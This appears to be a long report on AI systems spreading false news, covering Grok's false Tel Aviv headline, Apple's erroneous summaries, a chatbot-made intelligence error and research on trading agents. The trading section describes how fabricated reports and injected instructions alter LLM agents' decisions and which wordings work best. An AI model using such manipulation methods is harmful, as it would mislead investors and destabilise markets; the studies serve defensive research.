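On 1 April Israel had bombed Iran's embassy in Damascus, killing two generals and other officers, so Iranian retaliation seemed likely. Posts on X then shared a ten-second clip of explosions. One post, from an account that promised breaking news alerts from India, claimed in its caption that Iran had started to attack Tel Aviv with "heavy missiles; fires of hell are burning", according to EBU Spotlight's *Video claiming to show Iranian attack on Tel Aviv is from Ukraine*, a fact-check by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters.

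The clip was real footage from a different war. The fact-checkers searched the web for its frames and found longer versions from late March, which showed a Ukrainian missile strike on Russian warships at Sevastopol, in Crimea. *The Telegraph* had published 74 seconds of the same video on 24 March under an accurate headline.

Mashable's *Elon Musk's X pushed a fake headline about Iran attacking Israel* (2024) describes what probably happened next:

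1. Many accounts with paid blue check marks posted the same text about an attack within a short time.
2. X's software detected the surge and created a story page for it in Explore, the site's section for trending topics.
3. Grok wrote a headline and a short summary from the posts.
4. X showed the headline in the right-hand column of the home page, where trending topics appear.

Mashable inferred the middle steps from what it saw on the page and from X's description of the feature. The wording supports this account, since "Heavy Missiles" is a phrase from the posts.

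No editor reviewed what Grok wrote from users' posts before it appeared on the home page. In 2020 Twitter (now X) had hired editors to explain why topics were trending, and a year later it brought in the AP and Reuters to help. Musk laid off the editors after he bought the company in October 2022, and the explanations disappeared. X began rolling out the redesigned Explore page, with Grok now writing the explanations, on the day of the false headline. Small print below the text warned that Grok "can make mistakes" and told readers to "verify its outputs", but most readers had less time and fewer sources for checking than Twitter's editors had.

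Mashable's reconstruction suggests that Grok repeated a claim already made in posts, that Iran was attacking, although Mashable's headline says Grok "made it up". The case therefore resembles circular sourcing more than AI invention. Grok made the rumour look like news, with a headline that gave no hint that the claim came from accounts copying one another. One version of the post that EBU Spotlight found included the words "Unverified Source" and "Is This Real ?", but Grok's headline expressed no such doubt.

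Mashable reported that hundreds of millions of people saw that column of the home page every day, but gave no figure for the headline itself. The headline appeared on screen during a broadcast by Hasan Piker, a popular streamer. The clip reached Facebook by 7 April, and about four days later Thomas (2024), in *No, Iran has not started attacking Tel Aviv*, was still correcting the claim for Euronews. Neither fact-check mentions a government or a market reacting. Israel's government and Tel Aviv's residents could see at once that no missiles were landing on the city.

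X does not appear to have apologised for the headline or explained it. The day after it appeared, X made Grok available to all its Premium subscribers. A month later it launched "Stories", a set of Grok-written news summaries that at first cited no news outlets, according to Bloomberg (2024). In TheWrap's *Elon Musk's Plan For AI News*, Musk told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that Grok would not read the articles themselves. "It's summarizing what people say on X," he said, sometimes from tens of thousands of posts. He also promised better citations.

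Under that design, accurately summarising a false rumour produces a false headline. Reading more posts doesn't help if they all copy the same one. Citations would help if they led readers to a reporter who had checked the claim, but a link to the account in India would only have shown where the rumour came from.

Iran did attack Israel with more than 300 drones and missiles on the night of 13 April, nine days after the headline. Like Bloomberg's invasion headline, X's false report described an event that many people expected. It could also have done harm by giving people who learned on 5 April that it was wrong a reason to doubt the real news on the 13th.

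### Apple's summaries under the BBC's name

Unlike Grok's headline, which all users could see, Apple's notification summaries differ from phone to phone. Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, reached American iPhones in October 2024 and British ones in December. When several alerts from an app pile up, the phone gathers them into one message and a language model condenses each to a few words. Willison (2024), a software developer, understood that the model runs on the phone and has about 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The models behind the leading chatbots are much larger.

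In its first week in Britain, Apple's notification summary feature condensed three BBC News alerts into one notification that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione for the murder of Brian Thompson, an American health insurance executive, but he had not shot himself. The other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. The BBC reported that the notification appeared under its name, although a small icon marked it as a summary.

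Other publishers' alerts suffered the same treatment:

| Date | App | What the summary claimed | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2024 | *The New York Times* | "Netanyahu arrested" | The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the arrest of Israel's prime minister |
| 3 January 2025 | BBC News | Luke Littler had won the world darts championship | He had won his semi-final |
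| 3 January 2025 | BBC Sport | The tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay | The story was probably about a Brazilian player, Joao Lucas Reis da Silva |
| 15 January 2025 | *The Washington Post* | Pete Hegseth had lost his job, and the Senate had confirmed Pam Bondi and Marco Rubio | None of this had happened |

The darts case comes from the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*, and the last row from a CNN report carried by KRDO, a Colorado television station. Hegseth could not have lost the job of defence secretary, because the Senate had not yet voted on his nomination. Fowler (2025), the *Washington Post* columnist who received that summary, had earlier seen one claiming that Donald Trump had endorsed Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, for president.

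The Netanyahu and Littler errors are the most relevant to crisis news because in both, the summary presented a step towards an event as the event itself. Littler won the final that evening, so for a few hours some people's phones showed a premature version of the BBC's accurate alert. The same shortening could turn "Ruritania's parliament authorises strikes" into "Ruritania strikes", even if the newsroom made no mistake.

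The newsroom would also struggle to correct a false summary. Each phone summarises the alerts it has received, so the BBC thought most summaries were probably unique. It learned of the errors from users' screenshots and could not verify the screenshot of the Netanyahu summary. A withdrawal notice has to identify the item that is wrong, but here the BBC's item was right and the false text existed only on some phones. The BBC could have sent a new alert denying the claim, but the phone might have summarised the denial too.

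### Apple's suspension and what it offers now

The BBC complained in December, and Apple declined to comment. In early January Apple promised an update that would make clearer when AI had written a summary, according to Silicon Republic's *Apple to update AI feature after BBC issues complaint* (2025). Press groups said this did not go far enough. On 16 January, the day after the *Washington Post* errors, Apple switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps in its test software.

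The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders said Apple should not bring the feature back until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. No newsroom meets that standard either, as Bloomberg and NHK had shown. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* quoted Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, as saying companies had no way, "apart from human oversight", to guarantee that a model would never invent things. Willison also argued that a person should review AI-written headlines.

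The phone wrote each summary for one reader at the moment it appeared, so nobody could review it first. Apple's realistic choices were to leave news alerts unsummarized, ask publishers to supply a short version of each alert, or accept some errors and warn users about them.

Apple brought back summaries for news apps, with warnings, in iOS 26, which it released in September 2025. Users have to turn them on, and a warning in red says "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information," according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. The summaries appear in italics above the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence." The first time the phone summarizes a group of news alerts, it asks whether to continue, according to 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*.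 Users can also report a bad summary, though Apple had not disclosed how many reports it received in the feature's first months.

Apple said it had improved both the summaries and the labels, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025), but the company gave little detail. Early impressions of the new version differed. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated*, published while iOS 26 was still in testing, found more strange news summaries. A month after the public release, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* found no reports of new controversies. Its writer used to notice about one wrong summary a week across all his apps and had noticed none since the feature's return. At the earlier rate, he would have had only about a 2 percent chance of seeing none in four weeks. That suggests a real improvement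 on his phone, although he was not checking systematically.

In early 2026, AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, asked Apple's model to summarise 900 deliberately ambiguous social situations. In 15 percent of them, the summary included a connection that the text did not contain (*On-Device Foundational Biases*, 2026). A Google model a third of the size did this in only 6 percent, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, so size alone does not explain the errors. Because AI Forensics wrote the texts to provoke errors and most news alerts are less ambiguous, the 15 percent is not an error rate for news.

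The current system, iOS 27, came out in September 2026 with what Apple calls the next generation of Apple Intelligence. iClarified's *iOS 27 Release Notes* (2026) lists no change to news summaries, and users can turn summaries on or off for each app, according to Apple's user guide. Apple may have replaced the model that AI Forensics tested, so the February result may no longer hold.

### A shooting that never happened

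Grok and Apple's software both reworded text that people had written, but some sites publish whole articles produced with AI. In December 2023, one such article appeared on NewsBreak, one of the most popular news apps in the United States, under the headline "Christmas Day Tragedy Strikes Bridgeton, New Jersey Amid Rising Gun Violence in Small Towns". Bridgeton's police department said on 27 December that the story was "entirely false" and that nothing like it had happened in the area in recent memory.

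The article had no byline and carried a notice that its author had used AI tools and that it might contain errors, according to The Star's *US cops say ignore AI-generated story of shooting that never happened* (2023). NewsBreak told Reuters that it removed the article on 28 December, four days after publication. If so, the report of a Christmas Day shooting came out on Christmas Eve. The company blamed the source that supplied the article, according to The Standard's *Top news app in US has Chinese origins and writes fiction*, which republished the Reuters investigation. Even if the source was at fault, NewsBreak distributed the story, and anyone checking the date would have caught the error.

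Police denied the shooting story three days after it appeared, and NewsBreak took another day to remove it. Hawaii's false missile alert, by contrast, lasted 38 minutes. A local shooting attracts far fewer reporters than a missile, so a false report of one can stay up for days. AI Incident Database's *NewsBreak Reportedly Published AI-Assisted Articles Containing Purportedly False Local and Community-Service Information* describes a more ordinary error that did clearer harm. NewsBreak gave the wrong hours for food distribution by a group called Food to Power, and the group had to turn people away.

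### What the error rates measure

These cases show how AI news errors happen, but not how often. The best-known measurement of their frequency is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the EBU published with the BBC in October 2025. According to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*, journalists from 22 public broadcasters, in 18 countries and 14 languages, assessed more than 3,000 answers to news questions. The answers came from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity.

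The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. This widely quoted figure includes poor sourcing and missing context as well as factual errors. About 31 percent had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.

The BBC's own study, published in February 2025, found significant errors in more than half of the answers from the same four assistants, according to the OECD's *Inaccurate AI News Summaries Spark Misinformation Concerns* (2025). The later study's lower figure of 45 percent is weak evidence of improvement because that study added many more broadcasters and languages.

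A newer study by Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, gave a worse result. It put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Anthropic's Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90 percent failed when Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources. Bias and sourcing are partly matters of judgement, so the 90 percent figure depends heavily on Forum AI's standards.

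The EBU's 20 percent covers only major accuracy problems, whereas Forum AI's 36 percent covers any factual error, and only on questions about elections. The studies also tested different sets of assistants, so the higher figure doesn't show that assistants got worse between 2025 and 2026. Together, the studies show that factual errors were still common in May 2026.

Neither study measures how often AI reports a war that isn't happening. Journalists can mark an answer about last month's election law because they know what the law says, but in the first minutes of a reported attack nobody knows the correct answer yet. The studies also count a wrong date and an invented war as one error each, and the invented war is presumably much rarer. People who ask a chatbot a question may read its whole answer and check the sources, whereas they get notifications without asking and read them in a second.

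A better test would replay the first hour of posts and agency alerts from real events, mixed with rumours that turned out to be false. Researchers could count how often a model presented a false event as fact and how often it dismissed a real one. The Tel Aviv posts of 4 April 2024 would make a good false case, and the reports of Iran's attack on 13 April a good real one. A model that called both attacks unconfirmed would avoid the false headline but be of little use on the 13th.

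### Why breaking news is hard for a language model

A language model is trained on text collected before a certain date, so its training data contains nothing about an attack that began ten minutes ago. To cover recent events, software has to find posts or articles and add them to the model's input. Even then, the model's output sometimes reflects outdated training data instead. In the EBU's study, ChatGPT still named Francis as pope after his death in April 2025.

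The input is also at its worst in the first minutes of a crisis. Many accounts may be repeating a single original report, as with the tariff headline. A model that receives only the text of the posts may have no way to tell who is copying whom.

The posts are also a biased sample, because people post when they think something has happened. On 4 April 2024, few people in Tel Aviv would have had a reason to post that their day was ordinary. A program that looks for sudden increases in posts will therefore detect the rumour but not that the city was quiet.

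Old material adds to the problem. The Sevastopol clip showed real explosions, but the caption did not give its true date or place. It is unclear whether Grok processed the video or only the words around it. Even a model that could analyse every frame would need to compare the footage with earlier videos, as the fact-checkers did.

A model's background knowledge offers limited protection against false headlines. A good model would probably reject an item as absurd as the Dow Jones one about Apple, but an Iranian strike on Israel was plausible that week, so a model that relied on plausibility would have accepted the headline. It might also have rejected a true report of an attack that nobody expected.

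The task can make matters worse. X's software prompted Grok to explain why a topic was trending, which presupposes that there is something to explain. The right explanation would have been that many accounts were copying the same unverified claim, but a system built to write news headlines may seldom produce that kind of explanation.

Better models should reduce Apple's kind of error, because the correct information was in the alert and the model misread it. A better model in Grok's place would have read the same false posts. It might have written "Unconfirmed posts claim Iran is striking Tel Aviv", which would have been true but still alarming to many people. To find out that there was no attack, it would have had to check sources beyond X, such as news agencies, Israeli officials' statements and earlier copies of the video. Newer models can run such searches themselves, though this may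 take a few minutes. A trader might lose money by waiting that long, but X had no such reason to hurry and could have kept the headline off its home page until the search finished.

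## An experiment with AI trading agents that read fabricated news

An AI trading agent can place an order as soon as it reads a false headline, whereas people who saw Grok's headline about Tel Aviv could check other sources first. In October 2026, two computer scientists at Texas A&M University published *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a test of how often false news changes what such an agent does. They collected about 10,000 decisions on the shares of 15 US companies, including Apple, Tesla and Exxon Mobil.

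### How the test worked

The main agent was about 130 lines of code around GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024. For each decision, the code gave the model one company's share price, technical indicators (statistics calculated from past prices), the agent's current holding and spending limit, and some news. The model returned "buy", "sell" or "hold" and a number of shares.

The researchers first recorded the agent's decision on news with no false item. They added one false item to the same news and ran the agent again, ten times in the main test. They counted an attack as successful if the action or the number of shares changed. To rule out chance, they reran 150 decisions with nothing added, and none changed.

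This definition counts any change, even one that doesn't help the attacker. But in 95 percent of the successes, the action itself changed, for example from hold to sell. In a separate set of tests built on realistic company events, 87 percent of the changed decisions went in the direction the false item pointed.

### False news and hidden instructions

Much research on language model security concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. In this experiment, hidden instructions changed the agent's decision 14 percent of the time on average, while fabricated news did so 62 percent of the time. The 14 percent includes one kind of instruction that tried to misuse tools the agent did not have. Without it, the average is 16 percent.

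The likely reason is that the agent had a fixed job, to trade on prices and news, and a false report fits that job while a stray command conflicts with it. Short reports of a single concrete event worked best, succeeding 79 percent of the time, and two invented scandals about company executives changed the decision on all 15 shares every time. Vague claims that the mood had turned succeeded about half the time. Adding up to 240 other headlines to the feed did not reduce the scandals' effect, though none of those headlines contradicted them.

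The study covers war news poorly. Its 22 published event results include takeovers, drug approvals and profit warnings, but no invasion or attack. The closest event to these is a false surprise in official economic data, which changed 49 percent of the agents' decisions.

Wording mattered a great deal. One invented scandal succeeded every time in its original form, but never after the researchers removed the source it named or the words that marked it as urgent, even though the claim itself stayed the same. This evidence is limited, because the researchers tried each wording only five times, on one share. The agent did match news to companies, and a false report about one company changed its decision on another only 7 percent of the time.

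### What the agent was about to do

The effect of a false item depended on what the agent would have done without it. A fake panel of technical indicators changed 91 percent of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12 percent when it was about to buy, because the fake indicators then had to outweigh real ones that supported the purchase. The false items' average success rate was 70 percent when the agent was set to trade aggressively and 28 percent when it was set to trade conservatively.

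When the agent already owned the shares, false news changed nothing. The agent's normal decision in those tests was already to sell, so bad news could not change it. The October study therefore provides little evidence about the situation that matters most in a crash, when many owners sell at once.

### Larger models and groups of agents

Wang and Saxena tested the same five false items on three OpenAI models. The average success rate was 65 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 44 percent for the larger GPT-4o and 45 percent for GPT-5, a model that reasons before answering. They concluded that a better model is not a reliable defence.

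The averages don't show that GPT-5 resisted invented scandals better than GPT-4o did. The scandals changed 43 percent of GPT-5's decisions, compared with 93 percent of GPT-4o's, and never changed GPT-5's decisions on Apple and Microsoft, where it normally chose to hold. But fake indicators changed 60 percent of GPT-5's decisions and none of GPT-4o's. All three models were at least a year old by December 2026.

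In most tests, the researchers put the false item under a label that marked it as adversarial, which may have made the agent harder to fool. When they placed it among the ordinary headlines, it changed 46 to 72 percent of decisions by four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of changed decisions rose from zero with the label to 46 percent without it.

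Adding more agents helped only in some arrangements. A single agent changed its decision 75 percent of the time in this part of the study. With three analyst agents reporting to a coordinator, which summarised their views for a trader agent, the rate fell to 9 percent. The summary kept the false claim but hedged it, and the trader usually did nothing. A chain of news analyst, risk reviewer and trader lowered the rate to 28 percent. When three analysts debated before the trader decided, the rate stayed at 74 percent, because the debate turned one false claim into an apparent consensus. This test covered only eight shares and one false item of each type.

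### Why a filter cannot read the truth off the page

If a broker screened the news before the agent read it, a filter based only on the text would have to treat identical texts the same way. A filter that blocked Bloomberg's false invasion headline would also have blocked the true banners that CNN and NPR ran 20 days later in the same words.

A good fake has a named source, an urgent tone and a concrete event, just as a true report does, though most fakes are not word-for-word copies. If a filter cannot use those features to tell fake reports from real ones, blocking 80 percent of the fakes means blocking roughly 80 percent of comparable real reports. Removing the urgent words and named sources would also make the agent miss real news. Checking for signs of AI writing wouldn't solve the problem, since Reuters and other agencies use AI to draft genuine alerts.

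Filters can catch hidden instructions, and could have caught the absurd Dow Jones item about Google buying Apple. To catch a plausible fake, a system needs information from outside the text, such as who sent it, when, and whether anyone else has independently confirmed it. Signed records of an item's origin could supply some of this.

False items written to look as if several sources agreed changed 62 percent of the agent's decisions, much as the tariff headline of April 2025 fooled traders. Wang and Saxena also suggest limiting how much an agent may trade on a single unconfirmed report. They did not test this limit, but a broker could apply it without deciding whether the report is true.

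### One feed, many identical orders

Human traders disagree about the same headline, and those who doubt it buy from those who sell. Many AI trading agents use the same few models, read the same feeds and have similar instructions, so they may all try to sell while nobody wants to buy.

In the study, the agent had $10,000 of its own money and could borrow another $10,000. Each false item that pushed it to buy led to an order of about $16,000. One such order from each of a thousand agents would total about $16 million.

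The 62 percent success rate is an average over many stories and shares, so using it to estimate 620 agents and about $9.9 million would be misleading for any one story and share. In the tests on company events, nearly half of all pairings of a story and a share succeeded in every repeat. A thousand copies of the agent would therefore often place close to the full $16 million or close to nothing.

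Robinhood (2026), a US broker popular with small investors, says that more than 150,000 customers have opened accounts for AI agents since May. If each customer's agent placed a $16,000 order, the total would be $2.4 billion, more than half the size of the futures sale that preceded the 2010 flash crash. This is an upper limit because it assumes that every agent has the same money, runs the same model and trades the same share. If only one percent of the agents placed that order, the total would be $24 million, which would barely affect Apple's share price but could move a small company's substantially.

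### Adding a market that reacts

The October study used past prices, which the agent's orders could not move, and included no other traders. The same researchers, Wang and Saxena (2026), had partly addressed these limits in an earlier paper, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* They measured how three newer models handled a holding of 300 shares, then let hundreds of agents with the same habits trade in a simulated market.

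A false headline claimed that regulators were investigating a company. In a market with 400 agents, the company's share price fell about 9.6 percent after the headline and then recovered. The agents together held $12 million of shares. When a program without agents sold the same amount over ten minutes, the price fell only 2.6 percent. The agents caused a larger drop mainly because their orders arrived within about four minutes, faster than buyers could absorb them.

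The result depended on timing. When agents made decisions at different intervals, from one minute to ten, 400 of them caused a crash (a fall of at least 5 percent) in 13 percent of runs instead of all of them. With 600 agents, the figure rose to 97 percent.

The "limit up-limit down" pause did not start in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, because its price band is based on a five-minute average that was falling too. A simple rule outside the language model, which froze new orders for ten minutes after a sudden drop, cut the fall to 1.1 percent. Stop-loss orders turned 400 of 450 simulated shocks into collapses of more than half the price.

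The researchers also replayed hoaxes that had moved real markets. The table gives the share of decisions in which each model sold.

| False report | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release about the company Emulex, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, 2013 | 99% | 96% | Almost never |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | 99% | 90% | Almost never |
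| Tweet about the drug company Eli Lilly, 2022 | 25% | 97% | 0% |

Luna's replies to the AP and Pentagon reports nearly always included a statement that the item needed confirmation. This is the most encouraging result in either paper, but the same model sold every time it received the fake press release.

Gemini's result came from a version of the AP tweet in which the researchers had replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President". With the original name, Gemini sold only 28 percent of the time, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. The model had probably seen the story in its training data, so a test that uses a known hoax may not show how a model would respond to a new one.

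The simulated market contained no people. In place of human buyers, it used formulas that always valued the share at $100. Real buyers would not know the right price. They might wait for a denial, which would deepen the fall, or they might spot the hoax and buy sooner.

### Lower success rates, and agents that herd less

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported a much lower success rate, with 26.67 percent of trading decisions altered on Bitcoin data. The system made small changes to real financial news, such as altering a figure or a cause, and learned from the agent's reactions which changes worked. The gap with 62 percent is probably due largely to the type of falsehood, since a slightly altered report gives an agent less reason to trade than an invented scandal. The asset and the agent were also different, so the two rates do not measure the same thing.

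An attack's success can also look low because of how it is measured. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) fed fake news to two designs of trading agent and measured their returns. One agent's return relative to the risk it took fell by about a quarter, while the other's returns stayed stable. The false stories still drove the stable agent's decisions, but the fixed structure of its trading procedure hid the effect.

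Studies differ on whether AI traders make markets less stable. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found that prices in a simulated market stayed closer to the share's true value as AI traders replaced random ones, provided the information was accurate. When every agent read fabricated commentary claiming that the share was overvalued by 25 to 30 percent, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The commentary also told agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly tested how they responded to hidden instructions.

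Ross and colleagues found that more capable models acted more alike, even when they came from different companies. That suggests brokers cannot fix the problem just by offering models from several suppliers. The hoax replays suggest otherwise, since Luna held while the other two models sold, but they included only three models.

Other experiments found AI traders steadier than people. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, tested models in a laboratory market in which human traders usually create bubbles. The models' strategies varied less than people's, and the models did not reliably produce large bubbles. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), covers Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents herded less than people did.

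These findings can be reconciled. Herding means copying other traders, and an agent that ignores the crowd may avoid a bubble. But a thousand agents can sell together without copying anyone if each reads the same false headline and responds in the same way.

### What brokers and regulators report

Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents in May 2026. In September it announced agents inside its own app for millions of users, who can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Robinhood's count of accounts does not show how many agents trade on news, how much money they control or how often they buy the same shares. Turning the $16,000 example into a forecast would require those numbers.

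Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman 13 questions about trading agents at retail brokers, including some on herding and correlated trading decisions, Law360 reported in *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. The Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could set off a market meltdown. In December the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokerage firms, told them to tighten their controls on AI, according to Almazora (2026) in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*.

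US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on managing the risks of financial models in April 2026 but left AI agents outside its scope, according to Ren and colleagues. The European Union's markets regulator, by contrast, holds an investment firm fully responsible for trading algorithms it gets from someone else.

An older SEC rule requires brokers with direct access to the market to block orders above preset credit or capital limits. A $16,000 order from a customer with $20,000 to spend would pass that check, and so would a thousand such orders from different customers in the same four minutes. To notice the pattern, a broker would have to compare its customers' accounts to find agents trading the same way, and it still would not see the agents at other brokers.

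## False reports that reached governments: Pakistan, Qatar, Poland and a Chinese ship

A false headline can lead an AI trading agent to lose money or a defence minister to threaten another country. On 23 December 2016 Khawaja Muhammad Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, read a false report that Israel had threatened his country with a nuclear attack. He replied on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too".

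### An invented threat to Pakistan

The story came from the website AWD News, which had published it three days earlier, according to NDTV. In the headline, Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan if it sent ground troops into Syria. The story had clear signs of being fake. It attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had left the post seven months before, and the first paragraph contradicted the headline, as Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) pointed out.

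Israel's Defence Ministry replied on Twitter the next day that Ya'alon had never said it, in a post that TRT World's *Pakistani defence minister falls victim to fake news* reproduced. Pakistani officials then criticised Asif, and a diplomat said he had relied on fake news and consulted nobody, according to The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat*. Asif deleted the tweet, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks.

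Asif could have asked his ministry, diplomats and intelligence service about the report, but Twitter let him respond without consulting them. Pakistan and Israel have no diplomatic relations, so he could not easily have called his Israeli counterpart. Because he made his mistake in public, the Israelis could see what he believed and correct it within a day. If he had instead quietly asked for forces to go on alert, nobody in Israel would have known there was anything to deny.

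### Planted words in Doha and Warsaw

Shortly after midnight on 24 May 2017, hackers posted invented remarks by Qatar's ruler, Emir Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, on the website of the state-run Qatar News Agency. The remarks were friendly to Iran and the Palestinian group Hamas, and suggested that Donald Trump might not last long in office. Qatar's government soon said the agency had been hacked, but broadcasters in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates kept reporting the remarks as genuine, and both countries blocked Qatari news sites.

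On 5 June Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar. Saudi Arabia shut Qatar's only land border, and all four closed their airspace to Qatari planes. Two days later Turkey's parliament approved sending more troops to its base in Qatar. The blockade lasted until January 2021.

The hoax probably did not fool the governments that acted on it. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2017 that, according to US intelligence officials, senior members of the UAE government had discussed the plan the day before the hack. The UAE denied any part in it. The quarrel was also much older than the remarks, as Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain had withdrawn their ambassadors from Qatar in 2014. The demands they and Egypt made in June 2017, such as closing Al Jazeera and the Turkish base, did not depend on whether the emir had made the remarks in May. The false report probably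 gave them an occasion for a step they already wanted to take. Qatar's quick denial made no difference, because these governments did not seem to be trying to find out whether the report was true.

On the afternoon of 31 May 2024, nine days before Poland voted in the European elections, the Polish Press Agency (PAP) sent out a false dispatch saying that Prime Minister Donald Tusk had ordered a partial mobilisation. It said Poland would call up 200,000 people from 1 July and send them to Ukraine. PAP withdrew the dispatch within minutes, but it went out again and PAP withdrew it a second time. Tusk and his digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, blamed a cyberattack that they thought probably came from Russia. The Russian embassy said it knew nothing about the incident.

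In 2013, the hackers reached only the AP's Twitter account, and the AP used its newswire to warn subscribers. In Warsaw, the false text came through the news agency's own newswire, which editors treat as the reliable channel. The second dispatch also shows that a withdrawal notice cancels an item but does not stop an intruder who still has access from sending another.

Poland's government knew that it had not ordered a mobilisation, but the Russian and Belarusian governments could have misread the dispatch, since neighbours watch for mobilisation as a possible preparation for war. They had a month before the supposed call-up date to look for reservists and troop trains, and nothing suggests that either reacted. An intruder who wanted to provoke a military response would have chosen an event that left less time to check.

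### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. An analyst had produced the report with the help of a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

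CNN's story relies on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. The claim about the ship was in an internal document that was never published as news, so none of the newsroom controls described so far applied to it. But it went through a chain much like a publishing pipeline.

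The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, had intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials checked the intelligence behind the report, found the chatbot's error and called the operation off. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the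 analyst with finding the mistake, but that looks like a misreading of CNN's story. According to the passage reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials found it when they "dug deeper" into the analyst's report.

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The chatbot may have made the claim up, and most of the coverage treats the error as this kind of hallucination. But if the manifest listed, say, industrial pumps that a weapons program could also use, the chatbot exaggerated something real, a mistake human analysts make too. CNN also couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. An official told the network that a government chatbot would probably be a copy of a commercial product with government intelligence added, according to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started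 a war between the US and China*.

One of the sources said the report "almost started a war", but a similar mistake in 1993, which did not involve a chatbot, suggests that this may be too strong. The United States accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks before an inspection in a Saudi port found none. China was furious and the United States refused to apologise, but there was no fighting. However, China agreed to that inspection, whereas in 2026 armed Americans would have boarded without warning in the middle of a war. A struggle on deck could have killed people on both sides. The result would probably have been a grave diplomatic crisis, with a small but real chance of something worse.

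The commanders had some reason to find the report believable. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in December 2025 that American special forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized military-related cargo on its way from China to Iran. Schuler notes that the false report's familiar format also apparently made it look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers of such documents assume that an analyst has weighed the sources and reached a judgement, but this analyst had passed on a chatbot's judgement. The second use of AI then removed any awkward phrasing that might have raised doubts. In 2024, Grok had similarly turned a rumour about Tel Aviv into a tidy headline on X.

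CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common standard for catching them. Different commands use different tools under different rules. A strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released in January aims to give AI models to all three million of the department's military and civilian staff. Analysts are also reportedly under growing pressure to produce reports faster.

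*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, used the story to argue for joint safeguards rather than treating it as proof of American aggression. It appeared four days before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington, which may explain its tone. It quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that analysts must still check information against several sources. Chinese weapons designers have a similar worry about their own side. MiGFlug's *China's J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat* describes a journal article by Zhang Xianzhe, an engineer at a Chengdu aircraft institute, who warned that models can invent an aircraft's speed, weapons and radar range.

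### How much should one headline count?

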